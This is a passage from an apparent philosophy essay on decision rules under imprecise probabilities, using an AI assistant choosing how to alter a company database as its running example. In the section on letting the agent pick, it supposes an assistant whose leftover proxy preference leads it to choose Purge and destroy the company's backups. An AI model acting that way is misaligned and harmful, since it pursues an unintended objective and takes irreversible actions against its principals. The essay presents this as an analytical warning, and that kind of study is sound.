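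Mogensen argues that maximality permits a donor to give to either nets or Make-A-Wish. Most of the difference in expected value between the two gifts comes from effects over thousands or millions of years, and very small changes in the risk of human extinction can outweigh everything else. Mogensen cites a calculation by Nick Bostrom in which lowering that risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. The evidence doesn't rule out that nets raise the risk by a similarly small amount, through their effects on population, the environment or the pace of technology. If even one admitted probability function implies that they do, and Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value under that function, maximality doesn't require the donor to prefer nets.

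Mogensen expects the same result for other highly rated charities. It may also hold for projects aimed directly at the long-term future, since nobody can observe whether they achieve their ultimate aims.

With only two charities to choose from, E-admissibility gives the same answer as maximality. With more options, it might exclude Make-A-Wish. Family planning is presumably better than either charity if nets do harm by increasing the population, and other remedies may be better if nets do harm in other ways. Make-A-Wish would then not be best on any hypothesis, though it could still be maximal. Mogensen is unsure whether such remedies exist, because many sensible-looking programmes have had no effect or have made things worse.

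All of this depends on which probability functions belong in the set, and Mogensen admits that there is no accepted theory of that. One proposal, which Mogensen takes from Roger White, is that a person's range of probabilities should cover every objective chance that the evidence leaves open. James Joyce's counterexample is a coin drawn at random from an urn in which every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias. The coin's chance of landing on a given side could be anything, but the right probability is clearly one half. Another problem is that people don't always know what their evidence is. Mogensen therefore relies on intuition to argue for a wide set, and holds that the intuition is strong enough to put the burden of proof on those who reject it.

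Mogensen is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities and doesn't conclude that donors should be indifferent. He claims only that maximality is too plausible to dismiss, and that nobody has a convincing decision theory that supports those rankings without understating our ignorance.

### DiGiovanni and the critics

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, defends both wide sets and maximality. In one example, someone who has weighed the arguments might put the probability that a campaign to pause AI development would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe between 0.45 and 0.65. DiGiovanni concedes that slightly different endpoints would do just as well, but argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number, and that having to make some arbitrary choices is no reason to make all of them arbitrarily.

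That seems right about beliefs, but it is less reassuring about actions, because a shift of 0.02 in the lower limit changes what the assistant is permitted to do. Using a single number has a similar weakness, since the assistant's choice changes at w = 0.5.

DiGiovanni accepts that maximality permits a very wide range of actions when beliefs are this indeterminate, and attributes this to the ambition of improving the total consequences of one's actions for everyone, everywhere. Donors can still decide on other grounds, such as moral rules that don't depend on total consequences. This is a good answer for people, who already have such grounds, but a designer would have to build them into an assistant, which means making another choice on the company's behalf.

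A later essay, DiGiovanni (2025), *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, also covers consequences that nobody has thought of yet. In it, one strategy is better than another only if it comes out ahead under every plausible way of assigning precise values to our vague descriptions of the future. DiGiovanni applies this rule to research on keeping AI systems under human control. The research might lower the chance that AIs permanently take over by two percentage points, or raise it by one, for example by making AI companies complacent. DiGiovanni acknowledges that these numbers are made up and argues that no better-supported ones are available.

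DiGiovanni quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, and disagrees with them about which probability functions belong in the set. Greaves and MacAskill don't think any reasonable set contains a probability function on which efforts to reduce risks from AI save only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how badly such efforts could backfire. Both sides could use maximality and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about whether to admit a few pessimistic hypotheses.

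In *Cluelessness* (June 2026), DiGiovanni set out the argument as three premises and invited critiques. That August, the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) published a selection of the replies. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

Vinding (2026) objects in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* that maximality lets a single outlier block a preference. Suppose that the expected value of an action, compared with doing nothing, ranges from a tiny loss to a gain of a million. Maximality leaves the two options unranked. Weak evidence that turned the tiny loss into a tiny gain would produce a full preference for acting, while much stronger evidence that moved only the upper end would leave them unranked.

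Vinding would rather have preferences come in degrees. In one version, the degree to which an agent favours one action over another is the difference between the midpoints of their ranges, divided by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If one action is better under every hypothesis, the agent favours it fully. For Merge against Wait, with the upper limit of w at 0.9, the degree falls gradually as the lower limit does:

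| Lower limit of w | Degree to which Merge is favoured over Wait |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 |

This removes the abrupt change at 0.45 but reintroduces α, because ranking actions by their midpoints is the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.5. That value of α is why the formula favours Merge over Wait for lower limits down to 0.1. Vinding offers the midpoint only as an illustration, and tentatively defends it on the grounds that it leans towards neither optimism nor pessimism and minimises the largest possible error. That defence will not persuade someone who thinks an assistant should lean towards pessimism when it handles other people's records.

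Ranking actions by their midpoints also violates independence. In Vinding's example, one action has a range from −1 to 1 and another from −2 to 0. Adding the same background consequences to both swaps their ranges, which reverses the ranking. Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, thinks this is a serious flaw in a measure of which action has better consequences. Vinding replies that it may be reasonable for the background to matter before we know how things will turn out, and that the flaw is in any case smaller than maximality's.

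Another commenter on Vinding's essay questions whether outliers exist. On this view, each probability function in the set is one way of making the same limited information precise, and a function less plausible than the others wouldn't be in the set. Vinding answers that if we can tell plausible functions from implausible ones, it would be surprising if none fell in between. Who is right probably depends on the hypotheses. When w is a frequency the assistant can estimate from past cases, some values fit the record better than others, and the fit declines smoothly. It is much less obvious what would make one guess about the next million years an outlier.

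The organisers received 76 essays. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the three judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning entries but did not significantly change their minds. Mogensen took the worries about outliers seriously but pointed out that maximality is a yes-or-no test of whether one action should be preferred to another. Clifton suspected that the edges of our admitted sets are so blurred that we often couldn't tell even which action has the higher degree of support.

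Thornley, who won first prize, used the argument from mixing to show that even a very wide set of hypotheses rules out actions that are best under none of them. Thornley concludes that an agent should choose an action that is uniquely best under at least one hypothesis. Purge meets this condition. Clifton's reply, which Aldred and Tremlett reproduce, is that this is very thin support, since the same action may be terrible under another hypothesis.

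### Thresholds of evidence

If the boundary of the set matters this much, a designer needs a procedure for drawing it. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed one in their 1982 paper, *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making*. In their example, Miss Julie is offered bets on tennis matches. She knows both players in one match well and expects it to be close, while in another she knows nothing about either player. She might give each player an even chance in both matches, but she has far better grounds for doing so in the first. Gärdenfors and Sahlin therefore have the agent rate each probability distribution by how reliable it is given the evidence, discard those below a chosen level, and apply maximin to the rest.

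The assistant could do something similar with the company's records. Suppose the company turned out to want household records in eight of ten earlier requests with similar wording. The best-supported value of w is then 0.8. One way to measure the support for any other value is to divide the probability of these ten outcomes under that value by their probability under 0.8. The ratio is 14.6% for w = 0.5 and 7.6% for w = 0.45.

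With a cut-off of 15%, which roughly corresponds to a conventional 95% confidence interval, the assistant discards 0.5, and both rules permit only Merge. With a cut-off of 10%, they also permit Split. With a cut-off of 5%, maximality permits all three actions, and maximin switches to Wait.

The cut-off still has to be chosen, but the company can check it against evidence more directly than it can check α. If the assistant makes many such estimates and later learns the true frequencies, the company can see whether the assistant's ranges contain them about 95% of the time. No record of past requests could show in the same way that α = 0.6 was too low. However, the records can't determine whether to aim for 95% or 99%, because that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Gärdenfors and Sahlin tie the level to how much risk the person is willing to take.

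Thresholds would also fail badly if the company had wanted household records ten times out of ten. The best-supported value of w would then be 1, which passes every cut-off, so E-admissibility would permit Purge on the evidence of ten routine requests.

### Sets that widen with the stakes

In Brian Hill's *Confidence and Decision* (2013), the agent uses a larger set of hypotheses when the stakes are higher. The sets are nested, and the agent has little confidence that the truth lies in the smallest and a lot of confidence that it lies in the largest. Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Hill later applied the idea to climate policy, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already attaches levels of confidence to many of its probability estimates.

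This gives sensible results with maximin, the rule Hill uses. For example, the assistant could use the 15% cut-off on a test copy of the database and the 5% cut-off on the live one. It would then merge the records in the test copy and leave the live records alone.

With E-admissibility or maximality, the same procedure permits only Merge on the test copy but both Merge and Split on the live database, where a wrong guess does real damage. Purge's possible loss of 1,000 raises the stakes, which widens the set of admitted weights. With eight household requests out of ten, a cut-off of one in ten thousand is low enough to admit weights at which Purge is best, so an action could become permissible because it is so dangerous. Sets that widen with the stakes therefore suit these rules only if the agent stops or asks someone when several actions are permitted. *Incomplete Preferences and Confidence*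 (Hill, 2016) develops a related model in which preferences are indeterminate whenever the agent's confidence is too low for the stakes.

Someone must still choose how much confidence each level of stakes requires. Hill calls this the agent's cautiousness and treats it as an attitude, separate from the agent's beliefs. The separation is useful because it shows that evidence can inform the beliefs but not the cautiousness. Setting the level of cautiousness is no easier than setting α.

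### Contamination around a best guess

A third method starts with a best guess and allows that it may be partly wrong. It admits every mixture that puts weight 1 − c on the best guess and weight c on any other distribution. Peter Huber introduced this kind of model into statistics in 1964, for data in which a small share of the observations come from an unknown source. With a best guess of 0.8, the lower limit of w is 0.8(1 − c). Split becomes permissible at c = 0.375 and Wait becomes maximal at c = 0.4375. Purge becomes permissible only when c is above 0.99, so the method protects well against Purge as long as the best guess is not extreme.

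Under maximin, contamination is a form of pessimism weight. The lowest expected value of an action over this set is

(1 − c) × (value under the best guess) + c × (worst payoff)

For Merge this is 6 − 16c, which equals −1 at c = 0.4375, where the maximin choice changes to Wait. The formula is the same as the Hurwicz rule except that it uses the best guess instead of the best case.

Still, c can represent something that α cannot, such as the share of past requests that somebody logged wrongly, which the company can estimate by auditing a sample. Walley proposed a model in which c is s/(n + s) after n requests, so it shrinks as evidence accumulates. He suggested setting the constant s at 1 or 2. If six out of ten requests were for household records, s = 1 gives a range from 0.545 to 0.636, and both rules permit only Merge. With s = 2, the range starts at 0.5, and Split becomes permissible as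 well. After sixty out of a hundred, both values of s leave only Merge.

When the range of w is narrow enough to leave one permissible action, every α recommends that action too, so that last result is not a clear advantage over α. Both numbers matter less as the assistant gets more evidence.

### Weights on the hypotheses

The designer could also assign weights to the hypotheses, so that outliers count for less. The simplest way to use the weights is to take a weighted average of w. If the assistant starts by treating all values of w from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then sees ten household requests out of ten, its average w is 11/12. Purge is then worth about −73 and Merge about 8. Purge would equal Merge only after 989 such requests in a row, whereas the threshold method admitted Purge after ten. But averaging leaves a single w, so the assistant is maximising expected value again and has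 no set.

Weights can also support a set-valued rule, such as one that permits an action only if it is best under hypotheses that carry at least 5% of the total weight. With equal weights on all values of w from 0 to 1, Merge is best on just under half of the range, Split on half, and Purge on about 0.1%. The weights could be badly wrong and Purge would still fail this test. This seems the most useful of the four methods for excluding catastrophes, although somebody must also choose the threshold, and the rule still ignores how bad an action is under the hypotheses where it is not best.

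DiGiovanni objects that there is often no privileged way to assign these weights. Someone who lacks the evidence to choose one w will usually also lack the evidence to choose a precise distribution over w.

Robust satisficing, which recommends an action that does well enough under as wide a range of hypotheses as possible, faces a version of the same objection. Analysts at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere have used it for long-term policy. In *Tough Enough?* (2022), Mogensen and David Thorstad ask whether it implicitly relies on the probabilities it is meant to do without, and why an agent should settle for "well enough" when it could look for the most robust option.

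Both questions arise in the database example. The assistant has to measure how wide a range of hypotheses favours each action, and treating equal stretches of w alike already weights them. It also needs a standard for what is good enough. Suppose w lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and the standard is an expected value of −2. Wait meets it everywhere, while Merge and Split each meet it on 62.5% of the range. If the standard is 0, Wait meets it nowhere, and Merge and Split each meet it on half the range. The choice of standard therefore determines whether Wait is favoured over Merge and Split, as the choice of a pessimism weight would.

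Thorstad and Mogensen suggested that people who are clueless about the far future can rely on simple heuristics. DiGiovanni answers that a heuristic supports an action only if we have reason to think it tracks the action's expected consequences.

Other models keep the weights but add an explicit aversion to uncertainty about them. In the model Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, the agent computes an action's expected value under each hypothesis, adjusts these values with a curve that exaggerates low ones, and then averages the results. The shape of the curve describes the agent's attitude to this uncertainty, and evidence about the company's wishes can't determine that shape.

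### When the company has to draw the edge

Records of past requests help only if w is a frequency. If w is the relative importance of two goals that the company has never weighed against each other, past decisions can still limit its value. If a manager who understood the consequences chose to leave a similar database alone when merging was the only alternative, then w was at most 0.45 for that manager. If another manager chose to merge in the same situation, w was at least 0.45 for that manager. Together, the two decisions would imply that w is exactly 0.45 or, more likely, that the company has no settled view.

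Where there are no such decisions, the assistant's designer can ask the manager. A range from 0.1 to 0.9 means that neither goal matters more than nine times as much as the other. A manager can consider and correct that statement more easily than they can name a pessimism weight. A rough answer can still be useful. Purge is best only if household records matter more than 990 times as much as individual ones, so a manager who is sure the ratio is below a hundred has ruled it out.

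## Picking one action from the permitted set

Even after a company has decided exactly what belongs in the admitted set, the assistant may still be permitted both to merge and to split, but it can do only one. Unless a person chooses, as a later section discusses, a further rule or an incidental detail of the software will determine which action it takes.

### Comparing worst results last

Under Levi's rule, as Bradley describes it, the agent first keeps only the E-admissible options and then compares them by security, choosing the one whose lowest expected value is highest.

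On Troffaes's coin, the E-admissible gambles are 1, 2 and 3, and their lowest expected values are 1.12, 1.20 and 2.28. Levi's rule therefore selects gamble 3. Maximin, applied to all six gambles, selects gamble 5, which is worth 2.35 whatever happens. Levi's rule excludes gamble 5 before comparing lowest expected values, because it isn't the best bet at any admitted probability.

Levi defends putting expected value first by an analogy with belief. Just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible, nobody should choose an option unless it is best under at least one probability they still allow. On this view, comparing the options' minimums can help someone choose among those that pass this test, but it can't justify choosing one that fails.

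The order makes a large difference in the database example. With w between 0.1 and 0.9, maximin selects Wait if a wrong guess loses more than about 2.2. Levi's rule selects Wait only if a wrong guess loses 12 or more, because Wait is not E-admissible below that. With the original loss of 10, only Merge and Split reach the second stage, where they tie at −8.

Levi's rule still contains a pessimism weight, because its second stage is the Hurwicz rule with α set to 1, and a designer could choose another value. The choice of α often matters less than it did before. On the coin, every α above 1/7 now leads to gamble 3, and in the original database example Merge and Split tie at every α. But if a wrong guess loses 14, all three actions are E-admissible, and the second stage selects waiting if α is above about 0.45 and rewriting the database if it is below. So α matters as much as it did before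 when mistakes are serious, which is when a designer would most like to have its value settled.

The security stage protects well against Purge, the action that destroys the backups. If w can be anything from 0.1 to 1, Merge, Split and Purge are all E-admissible, with lowest expected values of −8, −10 and about −899. The assistant chooses Merge because its lowest expected value is the highest of the three.

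This protection requires the designer to put the two readings on a common scale, which E-admissibility does not require if the assistant keeps the readings separate. If the designer multiplies every payoff under reading 2 by 100, Merge's worst result becomes −1,000 while Split's stays at −10, so the rule no longer ties and clearly picks Split.

### When an unchosen option changes the choice

Two-stage rules can violate contraction consistency, which both E-admissibility and maximality satisfy. Bradley takes an example from Seidenfeld, with a coin of completely unknown bias. The options are a bet that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, or £3 for certain. Both are E-admissible, and under the security criterion the £3 is chosen for its better minimum. Now add a bet that loses £1 on heads and pays £8 on tails. At every probability of heads, at least one of the two bets is worth more than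 £3, so the sure £3 is no longer E-admissible. The original bet has a better minimum than the new one, £0 against −£1, so adding the new bet changes the choice from the £3 to the original bet, even though the new bet is not chosen.

The assistant's choice can also change when it gains an option that it doesn't choose. Suppose w lies between 0.2 and 0.9. If the assistant can only merge or wait, it waits. If it can also split records, Wait is no longer E-admissible, and the assistant merges because Merge has a higher security level (−6) than Split (−8). Whoever decides which options the assistant has could exploit this.

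Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that some violations of this kind are legitimate. For Nehring, a rational response to ambiguity (uncertainty without definite probabilities) aims at robustness. Which choice is robust depends on the context, so robust choices need not satisfy the standard consistency conditions. If we insist on consistency anyway, aversion to ambiguity is, in Nehring's term, a "semi-rational" response. The argument has some force, because waiting is a worse compromise when the assistant can also split, at least if there is a correct but unknown w. It is harder to accept that being able to split should count in favour of merging.

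The failure also affects how an agent searches a long menu. Suppose a program divides the six coin gambles into two batches, one with gambles 3 and 5 and the other with gambles 1, 2, 4 and 6, and applies Levi's full rule to each. From the first batch it picks gamble 5, because both gambles are E-admissible when they are the only options and gamble 5 has the better worst result. From the second it picks gamble 2. Gamble 5 then beats gamble 2 because its worst result is better. The program therefore chooses gamble 5, the maximin choice, although the same rule applied to the whole menu selects gamble 3. The program can avoid this by finishing the E-admissibility stage for the whole menu, in batches if necessary, and only then comparing worst results.

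Levi's rule also inherits faults from maximin. When a menu has only two options and both are E-admissible, the rule chooses between them by security alone. It therefore violates independence in the earlier example with a die and a coin. An assistant that uses it also accepts a loss to avoid the free clue about the company's wishes, as it did under maximin. Applied to whole plans, the rule selects the plan of looking at the clue and then betting regardless of what it shows, but this helps only if the assistant sticks to the plan.

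### Choosing at random

A random device seems to avoid the question of pessimism, since it favours nothing. But it needs probabilities, and somebody has to set them.

If the assistant merges with probability q and splits otherwise, its expected value is (2q − 1)(20w − 10). With a fair coin, q is 0.5 and the value is 0 at every w. The further q moves from 0.5, the more the assistant stands to gain or lose. A Hurwicz agent that could choose q would pick the seemingly neutral fair coin if it were pessimistic (α above 0.5), and would simply merge or split if it were optimistic (α below 0.5).

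Equal probabilities, like equal weights on states, also make the result depend on how the designer divides up the options. If two slightly different ways to merge are permissible along with Split, an assistant that gives every permitted action the same chance will merge two times in three. If Purge is permissible alongside Merge and Split, the assistant will destroy the company's backups one time in three. The designer could give Purge a much smaller chance, but that would require deciding how much its worst case should count, which was the purpose of α.

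As with the earlier toss between gambles 1 and 2, a lottery over permissible actions can also be worse than one of those actions at every admitted probability. Picking gambles 1, 2 and 3 with equal chances is worth 2 + p/3, which is less than gamble 3 at every p, and less than even gamble 5, which E-admissibility excludes.

A designer can prevent such losses by allowing only E-admissible lotteries, but this restriction does not determine whether to mix gamble 3 with gamble 1 or with gamble 2, or in what proportion.

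### Letting the agent pick

The designer could also let the agent take any permitted action. The choice then depends on how the agent is built. A simple program may return the first permitted action on its list. A trained system may have tendencies that nobody wrote down, and these will determine its choice whenever the rule permits more than one action.

Some of these leanings are harmless. If the program goes through the actions in alphabetical order, the assistant merges whenever Merge and Split are both permissible, and the company can find out why and change it. A leaning is more worrying if the agent optimises for it. Suppose the assistant has a slight preference, left over from an earlier objective, for whichever action leaves the fewest records in storage. As long as only Merge and Split are permissible, it merges. If the range of w reaches 1, Purge becomes permissible and the assistant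 chooses it. This tie-break makes the assistant pursue a proxy again, which the company adopted several value hypotheses to prevent.

The danger grows with the size of the permitted set, because an optimiser that picks whichever of ten thousand permissible actions scores highest on an unintended objective will tend to pick an extreme action.

An outside observer may not be able to identify an agent's leaning. If an agent always takes gamble 3, it could be using the Hurwicz rule with an α between 1/7 and 5/6, maximising expected value with a probability of heads between 2/5 and 2/3, or just preferring the number 3. Free picking therefore makes the pessimism weight hard to find rather than removing it. If a designer writes α into the program, the company can at least read it and argue about it.

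### How much of the admitted set supports an action

One could also choose the permitted action that is best under the largest part of the admitted set. Jansen and colleagues propose two measures of how large that part is, both for E-admissible actions.

The maximal extent of an action is the greatest distance between two admitted distributions that both make the action best. In the main calculation, distance is the largest difference in the probability of any one state. If each admitted distribution is the opinion of an expert on a committee, the maximal extent is how far apart two experts' opinions can be while both recommend the action.

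A long, thin region can have a large maximal extent without containing much. Their other measure, the uniform extent, corrects for this. Suppose we raise or lower the probability of one state by some amount and spread the opposite change evenly over the other states. The uniform extent is the largest amount for which some admitted distribution can be shifted this way, for any state and in either direction, while staying inside the admitted set and leaving the action best.

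With only two states, the maximal extent is the length of the range of probabilities in which an action is best, and the uniform extent is half of that. In the coin example, gambles 1, 2 and 3 have maximal extents of 0.033, 0.12 and 0.267, which favours gamble 3. In the database example, Merge and Split tie at 0.4 each. If the range reaches 1, Purge has an extent of about 0.001, so it cannot be selected.

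The measures give different results in an investment example. An investor compares ten stocks under five economic scenarios. The first scenario has a probability between 10% and 30%, the second between 5% and 10%, the third between 10% and 20%, the fourth between 20% and 40%, and the fifth between 15% and 20%. Only stocks 7, 8 and 9 are maximal, and stock 8 is not E-admissible.

| Stock | Payoffs in the five scenarios | Lowest payoff | Lowest expected value | Maximal extent | Uniform extent |
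|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 39, 10, 92, 88, 57 | 10 | 59.7 | 0.152 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 62, 52, 80, 71, 42 | 42 | 61.5 | – | – |
| 9 | 90, 8, 74, 70, 38 | 8 | 60.2 | 0.2 | 0.025 |

Maximal extent favours stock 9, and uniform extent does not separate it from stock 7. Levi's security stage also picks stock 9 if security means the lowest expected value, but it picks stock 7 if security means the lowest payoff in any scenario. So a designer who breaks ties pessimistically still has to choose between these two definitions of the worst case.

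Neither extent uses a pessimism weight, but both depend on the limits of the admitted set. If the lower limit for the coin fell from 0.28 to 0.13, gamble 2 would have a larger extent than gamble 3, even though the region where gamble 3 is best would be unchanged. Levi's rule would still select gamble 3. The extents also treat equal stretches of probability as equally important, which amounts to putting weights on the hypotheses. If the assistant keeps the two readings separate, every extent is 0, because each action is best under at most one reading.

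Choosing the action with the largest extent has a further problem. Adding a near-copy of an action can change the choice, much as two similar candidates can divide a vote. Let w lie between 0.2 and 0.9, so that Merge has an extent of 0.4 and Split has 0.3. Now add a second way to merge, worth 10.3 under reading 1 and −10.7 under reading 2, which is the best action when w is above 0.7. The two versions of merging now have an extent of 0.2 each, so the assistant chooses Split, although it would have merged without the new option. I think this rules out extent as the sole basis for a choice, though it remains a useful warning about an action like Purge, which is best over only a very small range of w.

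Stock 8 shows the value of the criterion that Jansen and colleagues place between maximality and E-admissibility, in which the hypotheses that support an action against different rivals may differ by at most ε. It meets this criterion once ε reaches 0.01. With scenario probabilities of 0.24, 0.10, 0.20, 0.26 and 0.20, for instance, its expected payoff is 62.94, against 63.04 for stock 7 and 63.00 for stock 9. Since stock 8 has the highest minimum payoff, Jansen and colleagues suggest that one could argue for preferring it to both E-admissible stocks. This is sensible, because E-admissibility excludes a clearly safer investment over a shortfall of a tenth of a point in expected payoff.

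As a general rule, though, it makes the choice depend on ε instead of α. In the original database example, waiting passes the criterion only when ε is 0.2 or more. If the assistant then compares the passing actions by their worst results, it waits in that case and rewrites the database when ε is smaller. Jansen and colleagues also mention measuring the distance from some outside view, such as the politician's own opinion, instead of the distance between experts. This would fix the point from which distance is measured, but the politician would still have to choose the size of ε.

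### Turning a partial ranking into a complete one

All these methods select from a permitted set. One can instead extend the ranking behind the set until it covers every pair of actions. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, prove that, under certain axioms, the extended ranking must be a Hurwicz rule.

They give the agent two rankings. The uncontroversial ranking contains only the comparisons the agent regards as beyond dispute, and may be incomplete. The forced ranking records what the agent would choose if it had to, and covers every pair. Both must be transitive and continuous, must not treat everything as equal, and must respect an action that is at least as good in every state. The remaining axioms are:

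- **For the uncontroversial ranking:** it ranks all outcomes that are certain, and mixing two actions with the same third action in the same proportion doesn't change how they compare.
- **For the forced ranking:** it is complete, and mixing two actions with the same certain outcome in the same proportion doesn't change how they compare.
- **For the two together:** if one action is both more secure than another and has more potential, the forced ranking puts it at least as high.

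An action is more secure than a rival if, whenever the rival is uncontroversially at least as good as a sure outcome, the action is too. It has more potential than the rival if, whenever a sure outcome is uncontroversially at least as good as the action, that outcome is also uncontroversially at least as good as the rival.

The axioms for the uncontroversial ranking make it a unanimity ranking, in which one action is at least as good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high under every member of a closed, convex set. An action is then more secure than another if its lowest expected value is at least as high, and has more potential if its highest expected value is at least as high. By the linking axiom, the forced ranking can depend only on these two values.

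Let 1 − α be the sure amount that the agent, in a forced choice, finds as good as an action whose expected value ranges from 0 to 1. The axiom about mixing with certain outcomes implies that scaling this range or adding a sure amount to it changes the equally good sure amount in the same way. An action whose expected value ranges from L to H is therefore worth L + (1 − α)(H − L), which equals the Hurwicz score, αL + (1 − α)H.

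The axioms allow any α from 0 to 1, though a particular agent's α is unique as long as its uncontroversial ranking is incomplete. One forced choice between Merge and Wait in the original database example would show whether the assistant's α is above or below 9/16, but the theorem doesn't determine which it should be. A designer can fix α by choosing different axioms. If the linking axiom requires only more security, α must be 1, and if it requires only more potential, α must be 0. An axiom of caution, which comes up again with default actions, also requires α to be 1.

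The theorem needs both rankings because forced choices alone do not determine α. Frick and colleagues show that a milder α with a wider set can produce the same choices as a more extreme α with a narrower one. For example, an assistant that admits every w from 0.1 to 0.9 and uses an α of 0.75 makes the same forced choices as one that admits every w from 0.3 to 0.7 and uses maximin. Both assistants give Merge a score of −4, and both wait.

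The two assistants can choose differently once evidence arrives. Suppose an email turns up that is twice as likely under reading 1 as under reading 2, and each assistant updates every weight in its range. The wider range becomes roughly 0.18 to 0.95, Merge scores −2.5, and that assistant still waits. The narrower range becomes roughly 0.46 to 0.82, Merge scores −0.8, and the other assistant merges. A company that had tested both assistants only before the email could not have predicted this difference. Frick and colleagues' axioms for updating also allow α to change when the agent learns something, for instance after a surprising event, so a designer who wants α to stay the same has to require that separately.

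The linking axiom is also easier to doubt than it looks. Gamble 2 has more security than gamble 1 (1.20 against 1.12) and more potential (2.88 against 2.80), so the axiom requires the agent to rank it at least as high. But if the probability of heads is 0.6, gamble 1 is worth 2.4 and gamble 2 only 1.6. An agent that adopts 0.6 as its working probability therefore ranks gamble 1 higher, which violates the linking axiom. It still extends the uncontroversial ranking to every pair of actions and satisfies every other axiom on the list. The theorem therefore does not show that every complete ranking needs a pessimism weight. An agent can use a single probability instead, though the evidence supplies neither the weight nor the probability.

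## Falling back on a default action

A designer can try to avoid choosing a pessimism weight, or a single probability, by naming a default action that the agent takes unless it has good enough reason to do something else. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, the economist Truman Bewley makes this idea precise. He drops the requirement that preferences be complete and assumes inertia, which means that a person accepts an alternative to the status quo only if they prefer it, that is, only if it has a higher expected value under every admitted hypothesis. The money pump failed against an agent that applied this rule and treated whatever it already had as the status quo. A designer can also fix the default in advance, for instance by telling the assistant to Wait unless Merge or Split is better at every admitted weight.

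### From inertia to maximin

Call the default d. The gain of an action a over d under hypothesis P is E_P(a) − E_P(d). If the admitted set is closed, a is better than d under every hypothesis exactly when its smallest gain is above zero. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) writes Bewley's preference in this form, with "at least zero" for the weak version. The agent therefore has somewhere better to go exactly when

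max over a of min over P of [E_P(a) − E_P(d)] > 0

This rule is maximin applied to gains over the default. The default's gain over itself is always 0, so the agent keeps the default unless another action guarantees a positive gain.

The inertia rule determines only whether to leave the default action. If w lies between 0.46 and 0.54, Merge and Split both beat Wait at every weight in that range, each by at least 0.2. The assistant must then stop waiting, but the rule does not determine whether it should merge or split.

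Suppose the default is worth the same amount, c, under every hypothesis. An action's smallest gain over the default is then its lowest expected value minus c. This is positive exactly when the lowest expected value is above c, so plain maximin departs from the default in the same cases. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, prove a version of this for agents that act many times, showing that maximising the smallest gain over the current policy reduces to ordinary maximin when the agent knows precisely how that policy performs.

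Wait is worth −1 on either reading, so the result applies to it. If the upper limit of w is 0.9 and the lower limit is 0.46, Merge is worth at least −0.8. Its smallest gain over Wait is then 0.2, so maximin and inertia both select Merge. If the lower limit is 0.44 instead, the smallest gain is −0.2 and both rules select Wait. If it is exactly 0.45, the smallest gain is zero, so maximin ranks the two actions equally and inertia selects Wait.

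An assistant that falls back on Wait in this way therefore has a pessimism weight after all, and the weight is 1. A designer who finds that too cautious could let the assistant leave when a mixture of the smallest and largest gains is positive:

α × (smallest gain) + (1 − α) × (largest gain) > 0

With w between 0.1 and 0.9, Merge's gain over Wait ranges from −7 to 9, so the assistant merges if α is below 9/16, the same value at which the Hurwicz rule switches. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule by Pu and Zhang that corresponds to setting α to ½. When a treatment could be either harmful or helpful, that rule treats the person if the best case is further from zero than the worst. It would merge the records here, since 9 is further from zero than −7.

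### A theorem about caution

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, derive maximin from a related idea. Like the theorem that led to the Hurwicz rule, theirs uses an uncontroversial ranking and a forced one. Here the uncontroversial ranking contains the preferences that a person could convince others are right, and the forced ranking contains the ones that others could not convince the person are wrong. The conditions on each ranking by itself are the same as in that theorem, with full independence for the uncontroversial ranking and independence only for mixtures with certain outcomes for the forced one. In place of the axiom about security and potential, two others link the rankings:

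- **Consistency:** if one action is uncontroversially at least as good as another, the forced ranking agrees.
- **Caution:** unless an action is uncontroversially at least as good as a certain outcome, the forced ranking puts the certain outcome at least as high.

The axioms hold exactly when one closed, convex set of probability distributions generates both rankings. The uncontroversial ranking then places one action at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The forced ranking uses maximin, comparing actions by their lowest expected utility over the same set.

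We can see why from Merge, whose lowest expected value is −8 when w ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Merge is uncontroversially at least as good as a certain −8.1, so by Consistency the forced ranking places it at least as high. It is not uncontroversially at least as good as a certain −7.9, so by Caution the forced ranking places the −7.9 at least as high as Merge. The same reasoning applies to amounts arbitrarily close to −8 on either side, so by continuity the forced ranking places Merge exactly level with a certain −8.

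The forced ranking satisfies only the weaker kind of independence because hedging between two equally ranked actions can be better than taking either one. A person who ranks Merge and Split equally at −8 may still prefer a fair coin toss between them, which is worth 0 at every weight.

Consistency is also weaker than it may look. When w ranges from exactly 0.45 to 0.9, the forced ranking ties Merge with Wait, even though Merge is equally good at one weight and better at all the others. A stronger Consistency axiom would rule out such ties, but *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) points out that it conflicts with Caution and continuity. Caution ranks Merge no higher than any certain amount greater than −1, and continuity extends this to −1 itself.

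Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as essential to their interpretation and Caution as much more demanding. Caution in effect treats any certain outcome as the default whenever the alternative is uncertain. With a slightly stronger version, which also breaks ties in favour of certainty, the only conditions they need on the forced ranking itself are completeness, transitivity and continuity. A designer who consistently applies the rule "when in doubt, take the sure thing" is therefore using maximin.

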